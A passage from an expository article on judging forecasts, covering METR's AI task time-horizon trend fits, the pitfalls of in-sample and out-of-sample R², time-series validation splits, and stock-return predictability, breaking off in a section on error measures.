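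Part of that gap may come from a change in the tasks METR used for the measurement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. METR had described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the previous tasks in its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so it could hardly have kept the old set unchanged.

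Still, there were signs of faster growth from the beginning. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and that growth might have sped up in 2024, but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

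One possible cause of the faster growth is that developers had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought this could either keep growth above its old rate or give it only a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after the measurements were updated in January 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training became a sizable share of computing costs. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

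### One record, several doubling times

METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, and R² fell slightly, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks had lowered the time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for some recent models.

The best model in the update was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes. The table projects that horizon one year ahead, using the doubling time from each period.

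| Data used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

A high R² does not help in choosing between recent data and the full record. Fitting only recent data allows for a change in the process but leaves few points, so the estimated slope is less reliable. Using the full record gives a more reliable slope but assumes the process has not changed. November's 27 hours fell between the first two forecasts. That figure would imply a doubling time of about five months since Opus 4.5, well above the reported 3.6 months, which suggests that the old and new tasks do not put models on quite the same scale.

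Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, faced the same choice in January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In response to this one very uncertain measurement, Cotra raised the forecast about fourfold, guessing that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. The November result, on different tasks, was much closer to the January forecast.

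### A sigmoid that fitted better

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

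The typical error is about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential. The variance of the 15 horizons is roughly 2,900 squared minutes, so R² is about 0.99 for the sigmoid and 0.88 for the exponential. METR's higher R² of 0.98 for the exponential is on the log scale.

The comparison favours the sigmoid for a reason unrelated to forecasting. Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimizing squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential by minimizing squared errors in logarithms. In minutes, a 5-minute error counts the same whether the true horizon is 6 minutes or 3 hours, so the last few models largely determine the sigmoid. In logarithms, the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 counts as much as an increase by the same factor at the top of the range. The sigmoid also has one more parameter than the exponential. Ge and colleagues warned that the two fits are not directly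 comparable because they minimize different losses.

A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for models released around June 2025, near the fitted inflection point, were about 100 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been near three and a half hours. A week before the paper appeared, METR had estimated 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although the lower end of its interval, 170 minutes, was below the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end was above it. The sigmoid had a smaller in-sample error than the exponential, but its forecasts were much further from these later estimates. The exponential's forecasts were also too low.

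This is not quite a failed forecast, because Ge and colleagues said they aimed only to show that existing forecasts were fragile, not to provide a rigorous one of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible. They also fitted a second model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the basic language model's abilities and one for the later training in step-by-step reasoning. In this model, the second inflection fell in June 2026, and the projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By November, the reported horizons were above both projections.

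METR has found no sign of a slowdown, so it does not fit a logistic curve. It explains that when the data come only from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but not evidence that there is no ceiling.

### Four curves with equally good fits

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, compared four shapes for how ability grows over time. It estimated each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, instead of first computing horizons and then fitting a line through them. A linear trend in ability corresponds to exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic trend accelerates, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating curve has a ceiling.

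All four curves fitted about equally well. In the reanalysis, each curve was scored on how well it predicted left-out observations from the rest, and the scores differed by at most about 6 points. The table shows the average dates at which each curve reaches two much longer horizons.

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
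| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

For the linear trend, the 95% interval for the 125-year horizon runs from June 2031 to October 2033. This interval assumes the linear shape is correct, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. It would be misleadingly narrow even if every assumption about the tasks were right.

A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out models from before its chosen starting point, and that with data back to 2019 the linear trend and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best. The author then added the older models, and the curves' scores differed by even less, about 3 points, though all the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible kink in the record. The added data did not settle which curve to prefer, because it mostly shows how growth behaved before the kink.

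Leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest is a better check against overfitting than in-sample R². But most of the omitted points have neighbours both before and after them, so predicting them is much easier than predicting the next two years.

### What a log scale hides

An error on a log scale is a ratio. The 12 horizons in the original METR study span 11.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation would be 3.4 doublings, and an R² of 0.98 would leave a typical error of 0.48 doublings, or a factor of 1.4. For a model with a true horizon of 8 hours, the fitted line could easily give 5.7 or 11 hours, a gap that looks tiny on a chart that runs from seconds to hours.

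A log scale also makes R² completely insensitive to some errors. Suppose every horizon is too high by the same factor c. Then

$$\log(c\,h_i) = \log c + \log h_i$$

All the points and the fitted line move up by the same distance, so SSE, SST, the slope and R² stay the same.

This matters for METR's data because nobody knows precisely how long each task takes a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

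How much a constant factor matters depends on the question. At a doubling time of 207 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which a trend reaches a given horizon by about eight months. Errors in the slope matter more over long periods. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the horizon started at o1's 39 minutes and doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month in 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. But someone who wants to know whether a current model can do a day's work needs the level of the horizon, which neither the slope nor R² provides.

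Equal distances on a log scale may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's regression treats these two tenfold increases alike. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted success on held-out data better than the baseline did. They do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially, but fast growth through the flat region may be a poor guide to the pace beyond it.

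### Looking further ahead than the fit

In many time-series models, the fitted value for each period uses the actual value of the period before. In-sample R² therefore describes forecasts one step ahead. A forecaster who needs a value 12 months ahead does not have the 11 values in between.

For a random walk with shocks of variance s², a persistence forecast h periods ahead has an error variance of hs², so its typical error grows with the square root of h. The table also gives the approximate R² over a window of 100 periods, 1 − 6h/100, again calculated from a ratio of expectations.

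| Periods ahead | Typical error | R² of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2s | 0.76 |
| 9 | 3s | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4s | 0.04 |

Persistence is the best forecast at every one of these horizons, so the loss of accuracy comes entirely from the distance.

If the walk has a drift and the forecaster estimates it from n past changes, the error in the drift accumulates as well. The variance of the forecast error is then

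$$h s^2 + \frac{h^2 s^2}{n}$$

The second term is negligible one step ahead, but it is as large as the first when the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

A small error in a model can also have little effect on one-step forecasts but make longer-range forecasts much worse. Suppose daily data follow a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.99, but the forecaster uses 0.95. One day ahead, R² is 0.979 instead of the best possible 0.980, a difference too small to notice. To forecast 30 days ahead, the forecaster raises the coefficient to the 30th power, which gives 0.21 instead of 0.74. The forecasts therefore return to the mean far too quickly, and R² is 0.27 instead of 0.55.

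A regression on time, like METR's, does not use the previous observation as a predictor, but its fitted values still depend on later observations because the line is fitted to the whole record. The further the line is extended, the more any error in its slope affects the forecast. The two ends of METR's interval for the doubling time imply horizons that differ by a factor of 2.3 after 21 months and about 10 after five years.

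### Evidence from forecasting competitions

These examples show that a model can fit the past closely and still forecast poorly, but not how often this happens. The best evidence comes from the competitions that Spyros Makridakis began organizing around 1980. Participants forecast the held-out final values of many real series, and the organizers compared the errors. In the first large competition, which used 1,001 series, statistically sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones (Makridakis and colleagues, *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods*, 1982). The third competition produced the same result in 2000 with 3,003 series.

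In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared how closely models fit past data with how accurately they forecast. They tested eight traditional statistical methods and several machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. The traditional methods forecast better on both error measures and at every horizon tested. A long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences, fit the past data better than simpler networks but forecast less accurately.

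Monthly business series are short, often with around 100 observations, and the researchers trained the machine-learning methods on each series separately. With so little data, flexible models could easily fit noise. Conditions were better for machine learning in later competitions. The fourth had 100,000 series, and although its few pure machine-learning entries did poorly, the winner combined exponential smoothing, which averages past values with declining weights, with a neural network that learned from many series at once. It was almost 10% more accurate than the organizers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods.

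Entrants in the fifth competition, in 2020, forecast 42,840 related sales series from Walmart, with prices and calendar events as additional data. Machine-learning methods, mostly based on decision trees, took the top places, and the winner beat the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, by about 22%. Complex models can therefore forecast very well when thousands of related series help to separate patterns from noise, so the 2018 comparison does not show that they forecast badly in general. But only about 7.5% of the more than 5,000 teams beat the benchmark, so a powerful method did not guarantee a good forecast.

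### When in-sample evidence is stronger

Economists often find that a predictor is significant in-sample but does not improve forecasts out-of-sample. Many conclude that the in-sample result was spurious. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian questioned this conclusion in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2005), arguing that in-sample tests often have more power (a better chance of detecting a real relation) because they use all the data.

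Suppose a predictor does in fact account for 4% of the variance of an outcome, and a forecaster has 200 independent observations. A test at the 5% level detects the relation about 82% of the time with all 200 observations, but only about 53% of the time with the last 100. Failure to detect it in the held-out half is therefore weak evidence against the relation. Out-of-sample comparisons are often less likely still to detect it, because their coefficients are estimated from only the first part of the record.

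Inoue and Kilian also rejected the idea that out-of-sample tests protect against data mining, the search through many models for one that looks good. A researcher can search held-out results as easily as in-sample ones and report the model that did best. After such a search, both kinds of test need stricter thresholds.

A significance test checks whether a relation exists, while a forecaster wants to know whether using it reduces errors. With n independent observations, adding one real predictor improves forecasts on average if it accounts for more than about 1/n of the variance, because estimating its coefficient adds roughly that much error variance. To be detected four times out of five by a test at the 5% level, it must account for about 8/n. With 200 observations, those shares are 0.5% and 4%. A predictor can therefore improve forecasts without being statistically significant, and one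 strong enough for the test to detect reliably should usually help, provided the relation stays the same.

Many time series may not meet that condition. An in-sample test averages over the whole record, so a relation that was strong for 20 years and disappeared in the last five can still be highly significant. Errors on the most recent data would show the change sooner, although a test based on them has less power. The ordinary in-sample test also fails when the errors are strongly autocorrelated, as in the regressions between unrelated random walks. A significant predictor does not by itself explain a high R², because the test can detect weak relations. In the example with 200 observations, it usually detects a relation with an R² of only 0.04.

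## R-squared on held-out data

When a model is tested on later data, extra parameters no longer raise R² automatically, so R² doesn't reward overfitting. But R² still compares the model with a mean, and the forecaster has to choose between the mean of the training data (the observations used for fitting) and the mean of the test data (the held-out observations). For a trending series, this choice can determine whether a forecast looks excellent or useless.

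### The training mean or the test mean

Suppose the training values are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the test values are 110, 120, 130 and 140. A model misses every test value by 12, so its SSE is 4 × 144 = 576. The table compares the model with three means. The expanding mean is the average of all values before the forecasted one, so it rises from 55 to 70 during the test.

| Baseline | Squared errors of the baseline | R² of the model |
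|---|---|---|
| Training mean (55) | 20,100 | 0.97 |
| Expanding mean (55 to 70) | 15,750 | 0.96 |
| Test mean (125) | 500 | −0.15 |

The gap between the first and last rows follows from an identity. For m test observations,

$$\sum (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2 = \sum (y_t - \bar{y}_{\text{test}})^2 + m(\bar{y}_{\text{test}} - \bar{y}_{\text{train}})^2$$

The last term is 4 × 70² = 19,600, so nearly all of the 20,100 comes from the series' rise since the training period. Any forecast near the new level therefore has a high R-squared against the training mean. Repeating the last training value, 100, for all four periods gives an R-squared of 0.85 against the training mean and −5 against the test mean.

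The training mean is a very poor forecast here, but it is known when the forecast is made, whereas the test mean is calculated from the values being forecast. The test mean has the smallest squared error of any constant forecast on the test data, so no constant forecast can have an R-squared above 0 when the test mean is the baseline.

The two scores can also disagree when a series has no trend. Suppose a forecaster observes 800 days of a random walk and forecasts the next 200 by repeating the last value, which is the best possible forecast. Its expected mean squared error is about 100 times the variance of a daily shock, compared with about 33 times for the test mean and 367 times for the training mean. The ratios of these expected errors give an R² of about −2 against the test mean and 0.73 against the training mean. The −2 doesn't depend on the length of the test period, because the forecast's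 mean squared error and the variance of the test values both grow in proportion to that length.

Most software uses the mean of the test data as the baseline for R-squared. Scikit-learn's `r2_score` does so because it receives only the actual values and the predictions, not the training data. The Stanford MSE 125 course chapter *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* uses the function this way. The caret package for R instead reports the squared correlation between predictions and actual values by default, which ignores bias.

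Some researchers choose the test mean deliberately. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), which makes forecasts for a panel of investors, measures each investor's deviations from the mean of the four quarters in the test year. The paper notes that this mean uses test-set information, so its R² does not measure improvement over a training-set baseline.

### The case for the test mean

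The Minimize Regret blog post *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* defends R² against the test mean as a forecasting measure. Adding parameters to a model does not automatically improve the score, and 0 has a clear meaning, since a flat forecast scores 0 when it gets the total over the test period exactly right. A forecast that scores above 0 must therefore have captured some of the movement within the period.

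The post's example is a well-known monthly series of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960, with the last 12 months held out. Forecasting the training mean gives an R-squared of −8.24, because traffic had grown far above its past average. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous year's values, scores 0.54. If the baseline were the training mean instead of the held-out mean, the seasonal naive forecast would score 0.95, and even a perfect forecast would score only 0.05 higher.

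The seasonal naive forecast is too low in all 12 months, by 48,000 passengers on average. The year before, monthly traffic had averaged 47,000 passengers more than a year earlier. Adding that increase to every forecast raises R² against the test mean from 0.54 to 0.95.

The test mean is still a flat line, so it remains a weak baseline for a strongly seasonal series. Minimize Regret suggests replacing it with the seasonal naive forecast where that forecast is reliably better. The post also describes a forecasting contest in which the trading firm Jane Street compared entries with a forecast of zero. Zero is hard to beat for short-term financial returns, and using it requires no choice between means.

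### Calm and eventful test windows

When R² uses the test mean as its baseline, it depends heavily on how much the series moves during the test. For the series that rises by 1 unit a month with noise of 5 units, a forecaster who knows the true line gets an R² of 0.92 on a five-year test but about −0.05 on a six-month test, although the typical error is the same in both.

Short test windows lower the average R² even when the data have no trend. If the data are normally distributed white noise and the forecaster knows the true mean, the average R² over m test observations is −1/(m − 3), which is −0.11 for 12 observations and −0.01 for 100. The average is negative even though no better forecast exists, because R² measures the forecast against the test mean, which is fitted to the noise in the window.

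A chapter from Stanford MSE 125 shows the effect in real data. It forecasts each day's air quality index in Los Angeles, where higher values mean dirtier air, from recent values and the time of year. It tests the model separately on each month of 2023, after refitting it on all the earlier data. Here are the results for three of the months.

| Month | Average absolute error | Highest index value | R² |
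|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6.8 | 64 | −0.61 |
| July | 27.6 | 210 | −0.14 |
| August | 23.8 | 208 | 0.61 |

March had the smallest errors of the year and the lowest R². Air quality barely changed that month, so even small errors were large compared with its variation. The 12 monthly scores average 0.18, and none is above 0.61. The chapter's model has an R² of 0.69 over all of 2023 when fitted once, on 2021 and 2022. The difference between clean and smoggy months counts towards SST for the year but not for any single month. Using the previous day's value as the forecast gives an R² of 0.66 over the same year.

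In an extreme case, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker (*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*). They had about 3.88 million readings, taken once a second. In one test, they cut the training record into three consecutive blocks, fitted each model to the first 90% of a block and tested it on the rest. A three-parameter physics model based on the ship's speed and depth in the water had an average R² of −2.78 ± 3.23. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, averaged −12.23 with the same speed measure.

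The errors in litres were often smaller in this test than in the others. With two measures of speed as inputs, the boosted-tree model XGBoost had a typical error of 59 litres an hour on the blocks, compared with 72 and 86 under two other schemes, yet its R² on the blocks was only 0.01. Chittamuru and colleagues explain that the short test segments covered a narrow range of conditions, which made SST small. They take the physics model's score as confirmation of this, since a model with three parameters has no capacity to overfit.

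That rules out overfitting, but a constant offset in the forecasts could also contribute to the low R². If forecasts are slightly too high throughout a calm stretch, the test mean easily outperforms them because it has no offset by construction. R² alone cannot distinguish the effect of a small SST from that of a biased forecast.

### Random splits

In many fields, researchers hold out a random 20% of their observations. With a time series, this leaves most test observations with neighbours on both sides in the training data, so the test measures how well the model fills gaps, which is much easier than forecasting. When a forecaster held out a random 200 days from a 1,000-day random walk and estimated each one from the nearest remaining days, R² was above 0.99. R² fell to −2 when the forecaster held out the last 200 days of the same walk.

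Chittamuru and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on the same ship records. Under the chronological split, they trained each model on the earliest 80% and tested it on the rest.

| Model | R², random split | R², chronological split | Typical error, random | Typical error, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17 L/h | 188 L/h |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23 L/h | 169 L/h |
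| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77 L/h | 65 L/h |

The low scores here do reflect bad predictions. The errors and R² values imply that fuel use had a standard deviation of about 170 litres an hour in the random test set and 160 in the chronological one, so SST per observation hardly changed, but the random forest's typical error grew elevenfold.

Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, which can memorize local detail but cannot predict values outside the range of their training data. Readings were taken once a second, so nearly every test reading had an almost identical neighbour in the training data. Repeating the random split with ten different seeds gave almost the same results, so stable results across random splits don't show that a model will forecast well.

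A random split does not always inflate R². In the Los Angeles data, the random split gave 0.66 and the chronological split 0.69, though on different test days. Stanford MSE 125 got similar results predicting basketball players' points, with 0.47 and 0.48. Both models were linear regressions with four predictors, which have little capacity to memorize individual days. The chronological split is still the right test, because a forecaster cannot know beforehand whether a random split will inflate R².

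### Rolling-origin tests

A single chronological split depends heavily on one test period. Rolling-origin testing, also called walk-forward validation or time-series cross-validation, repeats the test from many dates:

1. Fit the model to the data up to a chosen date, the origin.
2. Forecast the next period and record the errors of the model and the baseline.
3. Move the origin forward, refit the model and forecast again.
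4. Add up the squared errors from all the origins and calculate R² once for each horizon.

The training window can expand to include all past data, or it can have a fixed length and drop the oldest observations as it moves. A fixed window can be better if the process has changed, but it leaves less data for estimation.

Forecasters also need to respect time order when they choose a model's settings. Chittamuru and colleagues tuned XGBoost in three ways and tested each version on the same final period. One method used consecutive blocks but let the model train on data from after the validation block, and the settings it selected gave an R² of −0.004. Settings from an expanding-window scheme, which trained only on earlier data, gave 0.69. The third method, a three-block scheme, gave 0.33. The inputs and training data were also identical, so the difference came entirely from the tuning.

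### Pooling series of different sizes

A company with many shops or products often calculates one R² for all of them together. This pooled R² can be high even when the forecaster has no skill at predicting changes over time. Suppose a small store sells 8 and then 12 units, and a large one sells 900 and then 1,100. A forecaster predicts each store's mean, 10 and 1,000, both times. R² is zero within each store. But the mean of all four figures is 505, so SST is 1,000,108, while SSE is only 20,008. The pooled R² is 0.98 because the forecasts reflect the difference in size between the stores.

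The large store also dominates the pooled R². If the forecaster predicts 20 for the small store, twice its mean, R² for that store falls to −25, but the pooled R² is still 0.98.

*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* measures each investor's deviations from that investor's own mean. Doing the same for each store keeps differences in store size from raising the pooled R², which is then 0 in the example. The large store still accounts for almost all of the squared error, so a forecaster who cares about small stores also needs their separate scores.

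*A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations* (2026) models gaps between the cost of borrowing dollars directly and the cost of borrowing another currency and swapping it into dollars. With an expanding window, the pooled R² for 2011 to 2025 is 0.503. For individual combinations of currency and loan length, the median R² in each year averages only 0.261. The pooled R² is probably higher partly because lasting differences between the combinations count towards the pooled SST but not towards the SST of any one combination.

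### Stock returns and the historical average

Stock returns are a very different case from sales or share prices. They scatter around a fairly stable average, so that average is a strong rival. Finance researchers usually follow Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, who compare each forecast with the average of all earlier returns:

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar{r}_{t-1})^2}$$

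Here $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ is the forecast from a regression fitted to data through month $t-1$, and $\bar{r}_{t-1}$ is the average return through month $t-1$. Both forecasts use only information available at the time.

Campbell and Thompson calculated the average from returns going back to 1871 and tested forecasts of American stock returns from 1927 onwards. Many of their predictors had much shorter histories, so the average used more data. They kept this advantage because a real investor would have had it too. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) instead estimates both the model and the average from the latest 400 observations, so scores from the two methods are not strictly comparable.

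Estimation error lowers R² on held-out data. A regression has to estimate a coefficient even for a useless predictor, so the expected R² of such a predictor is about −0.4% with 20 years of monthly data. Campbell and Thompson note that an R² of zero is therefore weak evidence of predictability.

They reduced the estimation problem with two rules. They set a coefficient to zero if its sign was the opposite of what theory implied, and they set the predicted return over the risk-free rate to zero if it was negative. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were high relative to share prices, which in theory implies high returns, but the estimated coefficient was negative, so the regression without these rules forecast losses. In their main tests, the rules never lowered R² and almost always raised it.

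### Why less than 1% can be worth money

With both rules, a ratio of ten-year average earnings to share prices had a monthly R² of 0.43%. Campbell and Thompson showed that an investor should compare this number, which researchers in most fields would dismiss, with the squared Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratio, S, is the average return in excess of the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns.

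Their investor chooses how much to put in shares by weighing the expected return against its variance, with risk aversion γ. Without a forecast, the investor holds a fixed share and earns an average excess return of S²/γ. With a forecast, the investor buys more when expected returns are high and less when they are low, and earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

When R² and the squared Sharpe ratio, S², are both small, the proportional gain in average excess return is about R²/S². The monthly Sharpe ratio since 1871 was 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. An R² of 0.43% therefore raises the average excess return by about 36% (0.43/1.2). For an investor with a risk aversion of 3, that is about 1.7 percentage points a year.

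Part of this gain comes from taking more risk, and the formula leaves out trading costs and treats the measured R² as the true one. When Campbell and Thompson allowed for risk and limited how much the investor could borrow, the gains were commonly about half a percentage point a year, still before trading costs.

The same reasoning makes high values suspicious. A monthly R² of 10% would imply enormous profits, and Campbell and Thompson thought investors should suspect that such regressions are spurious. Larger values are more believable at long horizons because S² grows with the horizon. Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026) quotes an abstract by Rui Ma and colleagues that reports an out-of-sample R² of over 50% for ten-year returns. But even 150 years of data contain only 15 separate decades, so such an estimate rests on very few independent outcomes.

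### The dispute over predicting the stock market

Campbell and Thompson were replying to Goyal and Welch's *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2007), which re-examined the variables that researchers had proposed for predicting the equity premium, the return on shares above the risk-free rate. Goyal and Welch found that models using these variables had predicted poorly for 30 years, both in-sample and out-of-sample, and would not have helped an investor time the market.

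The two sides disagreed partly about what to test. Goyal and Welch judged the regressions as researchers had published them. Campbell and Thompson asked how a sensible investor would have used them. That is a reasonable question, but they already knew decades of returns when they chose the investor's rules. They also found that the ratios of earnings and dividends to share prices predicted returns best between 1927 and 1956 and worst after 1980.

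A poor score over a few decades does not prove that a predictor is useless. In *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their paper, Campbell and Thompson showed that a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient can easily do badly for a long time. If a predictor truly accounts for a share R² of the variance and the investor knows its coefficient exactly, the chance of a negative score over m months is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√(mR²)/2. With a true R² of 0.5% and 20 years of monthly data, that chance is 29%. It is higher if the investor has to estimate the coefficient.

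The latest evidence favours the sceptics. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tests 29 newer variables from 26 papers, and the 17 original ones, on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. A few still performed reasonably well on both tests. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) compares its own set of predictors with the expanding average and finds robust out-of-sample predictive power only for the dividend–price ratio.

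### Getting the direction right

A forecast can have an R² near zero and still predict the direction of returns more often than chance. *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) derives a relation between the two measures, using a forecast of zero return as the baseline.

Let p be the chance that a forecast has the right sign, and assume that this chance does not depend on how large the return turns out to be. A forecaster who minimizes squared error should not predict a move of full typical size, because the direction is often wrong. The best forecast is 2p − 1 times the expected size of the move. With p = 0.55, that is a tenth of it. The resulting R² is

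$$R^2 = \kappa(2p - 1)^2$$

The constant κ depends on the distribution of returns. It is about 0.64 for a normal distribution, and Zhang estimates 0.55 for the S&P 500, which has extreme returns more often. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who always predicts a full-sized move has an R² of κ(4p − 3). The table uses κ = 0.55.

| Directions right | R² of the best forecast | R² when predicting full-sized moves |
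|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.55 |
| 55% | 0.0055 | −0.44 |
| 60% | 0.022 | −0.33 |
| 75% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A forecaster who gets 55% of directions right can expect an R² of 0.55% at best, and a strongly negative one if the forecasts are much too large. In Zhang's simulations, even correctly scaled forecasts sometimes scored below zero by chance. R² can be well above 0.55% if the forecaster is better at predicting large moves than small ones.

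### How uncertain the score is

Out-of-sample R² depends on how much data the model was fitted to. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, illustrates this with a study that predicted personality from smartphone use. The study's 1,821 measures of phone behaviour account for an estimated 22% of the variance in sociability, but a ridge regression fitted to 624 people had an out-of-sample R² of 0.088. A larger sample would have brought it closer to 0.22. Tipton also warns that if a study is just large enough for an expected R² of zero, its model will predict better than the mean in only about half of samples.

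The score is also a ratio of two estimates, each with its own sampling error. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, derived a standard error for it. Write MSE for the model's mean squared error on new data, MST for that of the training mean, and F for MSE/MST. Then

$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}^2) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(MSE) - 2F\,\text{Cov}(MSE, MST) + F^2\,\text{Var}(MST)}{MST^2}$$

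In this formula, the variances and covariance are those of the MSE and MST estimates. The covariance is often large and positive, because one unusual outcome can increase both estimates. Hawinkel and colleagues estimate the covariance by resampling the data or leaving out one observation at a time.

They applied the method to 62 rapeseed plants, predicting each plant's traits from its gene activity. R² for the width of one leaf was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.86. For the number of seeds, R² was 0.42, but the interval was much wider, from 0.03 to 0.82. Reporting only the 0.42 would hide this uncertainty.

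Hawinkel and colleagues also compared two ways of combining results from cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn. Adding up the errors from all the parts before calculating R² gave an unbiased estimate. Calculating R² for each part and averaging the scores gave estimates that were too low, especially when each part used its own test mean and the sample was small. Unlike pooling stores, adding the parts together doesn't create extra variation here, because the observations all come from one population with one mean.

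Their method estimates MST from the training data alone, which works only if past and future values have the same mean. A trend violates that assumption. For the series that rises from 10 to 140, the method gives an MST of 1,008, but predicting the training mean for every test value gives a mean squared error of 5,025. Their standard error also assumes independent observations, but forecast errors in a time series are often autocorrelated.

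For time series, forecasters more often test the difference between two sets of errors directly. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference in squared error between two forecasts in each period, averages it over the test period, and divides by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. Estimating the models' parameters adds noise that can distort such tests. In *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026) propose a version that stays reliable even if the tester does not know how the forecasts were made. Chittamuru and colleagues more simply divided their final test period into 100 consecutive blocks and compared average errors block by block. Treating millions of nearly identical readings as independent would have made every difference look certain.

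None of these methods corrects for choosing the best score afterwards. *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) uses foreign data to forecast daily returns on the S&P 500 stocks with four machine-learning methods. In an average quarter, the share of stocks with a positive out-of-sample R² ranges from 7.7% to 35.8%, depending on the method. For 56.2% of the stocks, at least one of the four has a positive R². But some positive values will occur by chance, and an investor would have had to know in advance which method to use for each stock.

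## Errors in units, in per cent and relative to a simple forecast

Even a reliable R² on held-out data does not give the size of the errors. A shop deciding how much spare stock to keep needs to know that size in units, and a buyer of forecasting software needs to know whether the software beats a simple forecast. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) lists three types of error measures: errors in the units of the data, percentage errors, and errors scaled by those of a simple method.

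### Errors in the units of the data

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The root mean squared error (RMSE) averages the squared errors and then takes the square root, which brings the result back to the units of the data:

$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |y_t - \hat{y}_t|, \qquad RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}$$

For the line through the six sales figures, the absolute errors add up to 21.1 and the squared errors to 78.5:

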